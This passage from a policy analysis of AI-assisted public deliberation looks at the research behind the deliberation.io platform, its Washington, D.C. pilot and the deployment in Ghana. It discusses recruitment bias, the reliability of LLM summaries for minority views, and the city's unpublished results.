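On that account, the dialogue prepares people for deliberation, much as reading a briefing does. The experiments tested that preparation, since all the registered outcomes concern individuals and none measures how people treated one another in a later discussion. By contrast, Johnson's *Can Deliberation Revitalize Democracy* describes research at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in which hundreds of people discussed contentious issues with one another for 12 hours on an AI-assisted platform. Compared with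 a control group, their opinions moved towards consensus across party lines. Giving a random half of such groups the Socratic dialogue first would show whether it improves the conversation that follows.

### Is the middle a better place to end up?

An extreme view may be correct, and a person can reach a moderate one without thinking. The team does not always treat moderation as the goal in its experiments. On guns, it counted a move from strong to mild opposition as success, but on the use of the military, it counted wider agreement to protect peaceful protest, which is not a middle position.

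Ordinary persuasion can also moderate people's views, so a shift on a slider is little evidence of how a person arrived there. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* describes a chatbot explicitly instructed to move people to the middle of the scale. In an experiment with 811 Americans, the chatbot made views on support for Ukraine less polarized than a neutral conversation did.

Nor do milder opinions guarantee more tolerance. Argyle (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and less consistent effects on how they regarded their political opponents' place in democracy. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people who defended their own view to the chatbot became less supportive of democratic norms than those who wrote the essay. (That result needs caution, since 44% of the initial responses were already at the top of the scale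 and could only fall.)

Enríquez and colleagues answer that deliberation moderates people because having to justify a view makes them reflect, not because it pressures them to conform. Participants' sense of control is limited evidence for this, since people tend to overlook bias in a chatbot that agrees with them. Their greater attention to other perspectives is better evidence, because weighing other views is part of judging well. None of the registered outcomes measures whether participants learned anything about guns or mental illness. Researchers who run face-to-face forums routinely test factual knowledge, and a short quiz before and after would have been easy to add.

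Another approach is to compare the effect of an AI with the effect of good human deliberation. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* sets out a benchmark based on four deliberative polls, which survey a representative sample of people before and after they discuss an issue. The polls had 2,460 participants in total. To compare the changes in opinion, researchers then had more than 4,000 other Americans discuss one of the same issues, or travel as a control, with an AI model. The Socratic dialogue would be a good candidate for the same test. The benchmark assumes that people in the original polls changed their minds for good reasons, which a critic could dispute, but it would at least distinguish an AI that moves people in the same direction as informed discussion from one that moves everybody to the center.

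## Running a deliberation with a government: Washington, D.C. and Ghana

In Washington, the platform became part of a consultation the city was already running, whereas in the experiments the researchers chose the topics and no official had to act on the answers. Mayor Muriel Bowser ordered agencies in February 2024 to check any AI tool against six values, including privacy and accountability, before deploying it. According to DC Government's *DC's AI Values*, the order also set up an advisory group, with members from outside government, to hold public listening sessions. The city held two in September 2024.

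### The pilot, from March to November 2025

The team began working with residents in March 2025, holding in-person and online deliberations on AI in education, according to The Stanford Daily. Enríquez told the newspaper that the city gave technology high priority but didn't know how the public felt about it. Neither the city nor the universities appear to have published how many people took part or what they concluded.

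The DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer, which runs the city's computer systems, announced the pilot on July 1 in *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform* (2025). According to the announcement, the office and the two labs would ensure that the topics suited Washington and covered the full range of residents' concerns. They would also collect and analyze the data and share a report when the pilot ended. The city planned to make the tool more widely available, depending on the results.

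The listening session followed on July 15. Edinger reported beforehand, in *Washington, D.C., Will Pilot AI at Public Listening Session*, that it would address language access, accessibility, communication and usability. DC Government's agenda began with half an hour in breakout rooms, where residents discussed how they would like AI to improve their access to city services. Everyone then moved to the main room for speeches and demonstrations, including one of deliberation.io.

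Most of what the city later reported from that evening therefore probably came from conversation in the breakout rooms. The DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *AI Public Listening Session* (2025), a November slide presentation, reports more than 100 participants. It describes the format as facilitated groups plus online dialogue on the platform, but it sorts the main requests by breakout group.

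| Group | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Homeowners | One property profile covering taxes, permits, maintenance and eligibility for programs |
| Parents and caregivers | An LLM trained on city services that finds suitable help and assists with registration |
| Renters | One chatbot for rights, benefits and requests |
| Students and working professionals | A single portal in several languages, available through any channel |

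The city summed up all four as a wish for "no wrong front door", meaning that residents could reach the right service without knowing which agency provides it. Residents also wanted plain language and secure data. The presentation doesn't attribute any finding to the platform or give the number of online comments or votes.

Residents kept using the platform after the session. StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*, published about four months after the July launch, describes how they answered a question, read and voted on other people's comments, and then answered follow-up questions, all anonymously. The central question was "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?"

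StateScoop treats this as the question residents had been answering since July. But the agenda for the city's next listening session, on November 3, listed ten minutes for Chen to introduce a "new" deliberation.io question with almost the same wording. The online question probably changed in November. If so, the earlier question is not public.

### Setting the question

The July question was worded as if AI would improve services, so a resident who wanted the city to use less AI had no obvious place to say so. The online question allows that answer, but it is so broad that officials would struggle to act on the results. Strong support for more involvement might mean support for grants to start-ups, training for workers or more chatbots on the city's website.

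Stephen Miller, the chief technology officer, told StateScoop that the city had no predetermined position or outcome. Officials could demonstrate this by letting the advisory group's public members help write the question. Under the lab's co-design method, the city would also say in advance which decision the answers will inform.

### Recruiting people to talk about AI

Washington recruited by open invitation. The DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *AI Listening Session* (2025) gave a registration link for the online November session. Chen told StateScoop that most people on the platform were D.C. residents and employees from all eight wards, with some from Maryland and Virginia. This is a good geographical spread, but the account does not include how many people came from each ward or how many worked for the government.

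An open invitation attracts people who are already interested, and mentioning AI may put others off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested the effect of AI on people's interest in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,850 people, using quotas to match the German adult population. Each person read about six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarizing comments, checking facts or recruiting a balanced group. The researchers randomly assigned three tasks to AI and three to human facilitators, and after each description asked how interested the person would be in taking part.

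People were less willing to join when AI did the task, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) on a scale where the average answer was 3.95. They also expected a lower-quality deliberation, by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). Both differences are modest. People were especially wary of AI for summarizing and organizing arguments, where researchers expect it to help most, but they rated AI about as highly as humans for fact-checking.

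For a city, who stays away matters more than the average reluctance to take part. Skeptics of AI were reluctant, while people who saw large benefits or few risks in it showed little or no reluctance. This divide doesn't follow income or education, so a city could balance its participants by ward, age and schooling and still hear from too few skeptics.

Washington's choice of subject could make this problem worse. The deliberation was about AI and ran on an AI platform, so residents who distrust AI had two reasons to ignore the invitation. If they stayed away, the results would overstate the public's enthusiasm for AI. Strong opponents might instead take part to object. The city could measure the bias by asking participants a question about AI from a random-sample survey of residents and comparing the answers.

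The city cannot use the AI without disclosing it, because the city's values require agencies to explain how they will tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. It could instead offer the same deliberation without the AI modules, or a session with human facilitators.

The German respondents only read descriptions and did not have to attend anything. People who have tried AI mediation may like it, as participants in the Habermas Machine study did. But most people invited will not have tried it, so their first reaction still matters for recruitment. Attitudes may also differ in Washington, or have changed since the February 2025 survey.

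People also seem to prefer speaking for themselves. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people tried three ways of drawing up a budget for AI safety. Most preferred joining the discussion in person over sending an AI agent to represent them or giving their views to a single AI system. An invitation should therefore make clear that residents will write their own comments and cast their own votes.

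### Residency, data and the choice of partner

The platform did not verify that participants lived in Washington. Miller defended this by saying that the city also wanted to hear from commuters. That is reasonable for digital services, which commuters use too. Skipping verification would be harder to justify for local budgets, one of the topics the office was considering for later deliberations, because council members will want to know what their own constituents think. The city could ask people where they live and report residents' answers separately, although it would have to take their word for it. Since Chen could describe participants by ward, the team presumably collects some location data already.

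Miller said that participants were anonymous, that only his team and the universities' team had access to the data, and that the public could scrutinize it. The last two claims are compatible only if the partners release an anonymized version, which the platform's developers have committed to doing. The partners discussed how long to keep the data, but Miller gave StateScoop no time limit. Officials should publish a limit before launch, especially because residents at the July session asked for reassurance about security.

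MIT and Stanford approached the city with the idea. Miller preferred them to a commercial vendor, whose work would be closed, because academic research is open and people can see how the city uses their feedback. The open-source code supports his argument, but academics publish slowly, and the public can't scrutinize results until they come out.

### Summarizing the comments

An official can read 100 comments in an afternoon, but not 10,000. MIT GOV/LAB reported in early 2026 that it had recently been exploring rigorous methods for summarizing deliberations. Pei and Pentland had already worked with other researchers on a large test, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025).

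Three hundred Americans wrote opinions on each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and health care. Five LLMs then produced 750 summaries from these 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

To compare more models, the researchers needed an automatic judge. Ordinary LLMs did this poorly, and their scores never had a correlation above 0.4 with human ratings. The researchers then trained a small model on the human ratings, which raised the correlation to about 0.48, and used it to score 18 LLMs from 0 to 1. The LLMs' overall averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Summaries improved as the number of comments rose from 10 to about 100 and then leveled off, so a city that collects thousands of comments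 will hear from more people but should not expect a better summary.

The summaries represented minority views less well than common ones. For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The gap between those who said yes and the rest was up to 0.08 points on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

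The researchers also used software to find comments with unusual content, such as a claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Across all ten topics, these comments scored 0.036 points lower than the rest, about half the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores. For randomly chosen comments, the gap was 0.001.

These two minorities overlapped by less than 10%. Some people who felt alone in their opinion held a fairly common one, while people with rare arguments often didn't realize their arguments were rare. An official who only asks participants whether they feel outnumbered will miss many of the comments that a summary is likely to neglect, so someone should also search for unusual comments and read them.

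The study's weak point is its automatic judge, which agrees only moderately with people and may give low scores to unusual comments even when the summary covers them. Asking the people who wrote those comments to rate the summaries would help settle this. Stronger LLMs have appeared since the test, but the gap for unusual comments was similar in all 18 models, from 0.031 to 0.040, so a city should not assume that a newer model will remove it.

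A more optimistic commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI can sort thousands of contributions into maps of themes while preserving minority positions. It cites Engaged California, which was first used for a consultation on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. A map may well protect a small group's views better than a few paragraphs of prose, because those views can have their own place on it. Officials would still need to check the map against the original comments.

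Washington's recap of the July session has a similar weakness, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The city announced "a unified message across every group" and reported no disagreement. More than 100 people may have agreed that city websites are hard to use, but readers cannot check. The city could have published the main dissenting comments beside the common themes, with the number of people who supported each.

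### What became of the input

In November 2025, the city committed to sharing a summary report with the advisory group, using the findings to guide spending on AI and its web portal, broadening participation through deliberation.io, and basing all its AI deployments on the six values.

Neither the city nor the universities appear to have published the pilot report promised in July 2025. It is not among the releases from February to November 2026 in the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *News Room*, and MIT GOV/LAB's early 2026 account of the pilot gives no results. The partners have not strictly missed a deadline, because they were to share the report once the pilot was complete, and StateScoop found that they had set no end date for testing. But they can therefore postpone the report indefinitely. The lab should know the harm this can do from its work with Twaweza, which lost credibility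 with funders while it waited for results.

There is also no public evidence that the input changed a policy. The city said the July feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in its web portals for the 2026 fiscal year, which suggests that the plan came first. The timing of *CTO Stephen Miller's FY26 Budget Oversight Hearing Testimony* (Miller, 2025) also suggests this, since Miller testified to the Council on that year's budget on June 12, a month before the session. The redesigned DC.gov that the city unveiled in June 2026 may reflect some of what residents asked for, but showing this would require the city to list the features it added or dropped because of their comments.

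The city's use of the platform seems to have faded. In February, Miller (2026) told the Council in *Fiscal Year 2025 & 2026 Performance Oversight Hearing* that the city had used deliberation.io for public input on AI policy, but he didn't say how many people had used it. *DC Government Hosts AI Public Listening Session for the Business Community* (2026), the office's May announcement of another listening session, doesn't mention the platform, although the agenda included time for feedback.

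Enríquez's web page, *Translational Research and Perspectives*, still listed Washington as an active deployment in June 2026. The online question may have stayed open, but the city has shown no public sign of starting a new deliberation since November 2025. The terms of the advisory group's public members end on December 31, 2026, so the people who were supposed to receive the summary report may soon leave.

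### Ghana

Even less is public about the work in Ghana. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says it has worked with partners in the United States and Ghana on AI in education, AI in digital services, human rights and governance reforms. It does not name the Ghanaian partners or say which country discussed which topic. The Washington sessions covered the first two topics, so the Ghanaian deliberations were probably about human rights and governance. Enríquez's page calls Ghana an active deployment too, but gives no dates, participant numbers or results. MIT GOV/LAB's early 2026 account mentions only Washington, so Stanford may be leading the work in Ghana.

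Ghana fits Enríquez's research interests. Stanford's *José Ramón Enríquez*, a page about his 2025–26 fellowship, describes field experiments on how and when AI-assisted deliberation can broaden representation and speed up evidence-based policy. It emphasizes low- and middle-income countries, where weak institutions and low participation are especially harmful.

Ghana would be a demanding place to test the platform. Many Ghanaians are more comfortable in Akan, Ewe or another local language than in English, and in 2025 the developers still listed support for multiple languages as future work. People without a reliable internet connection would also need another way to take part. If the deployment is one of the planned experiments, the team has a good reason to withhold results until it finishes the analysis, but it could still name its partners and publish the questions it asked.
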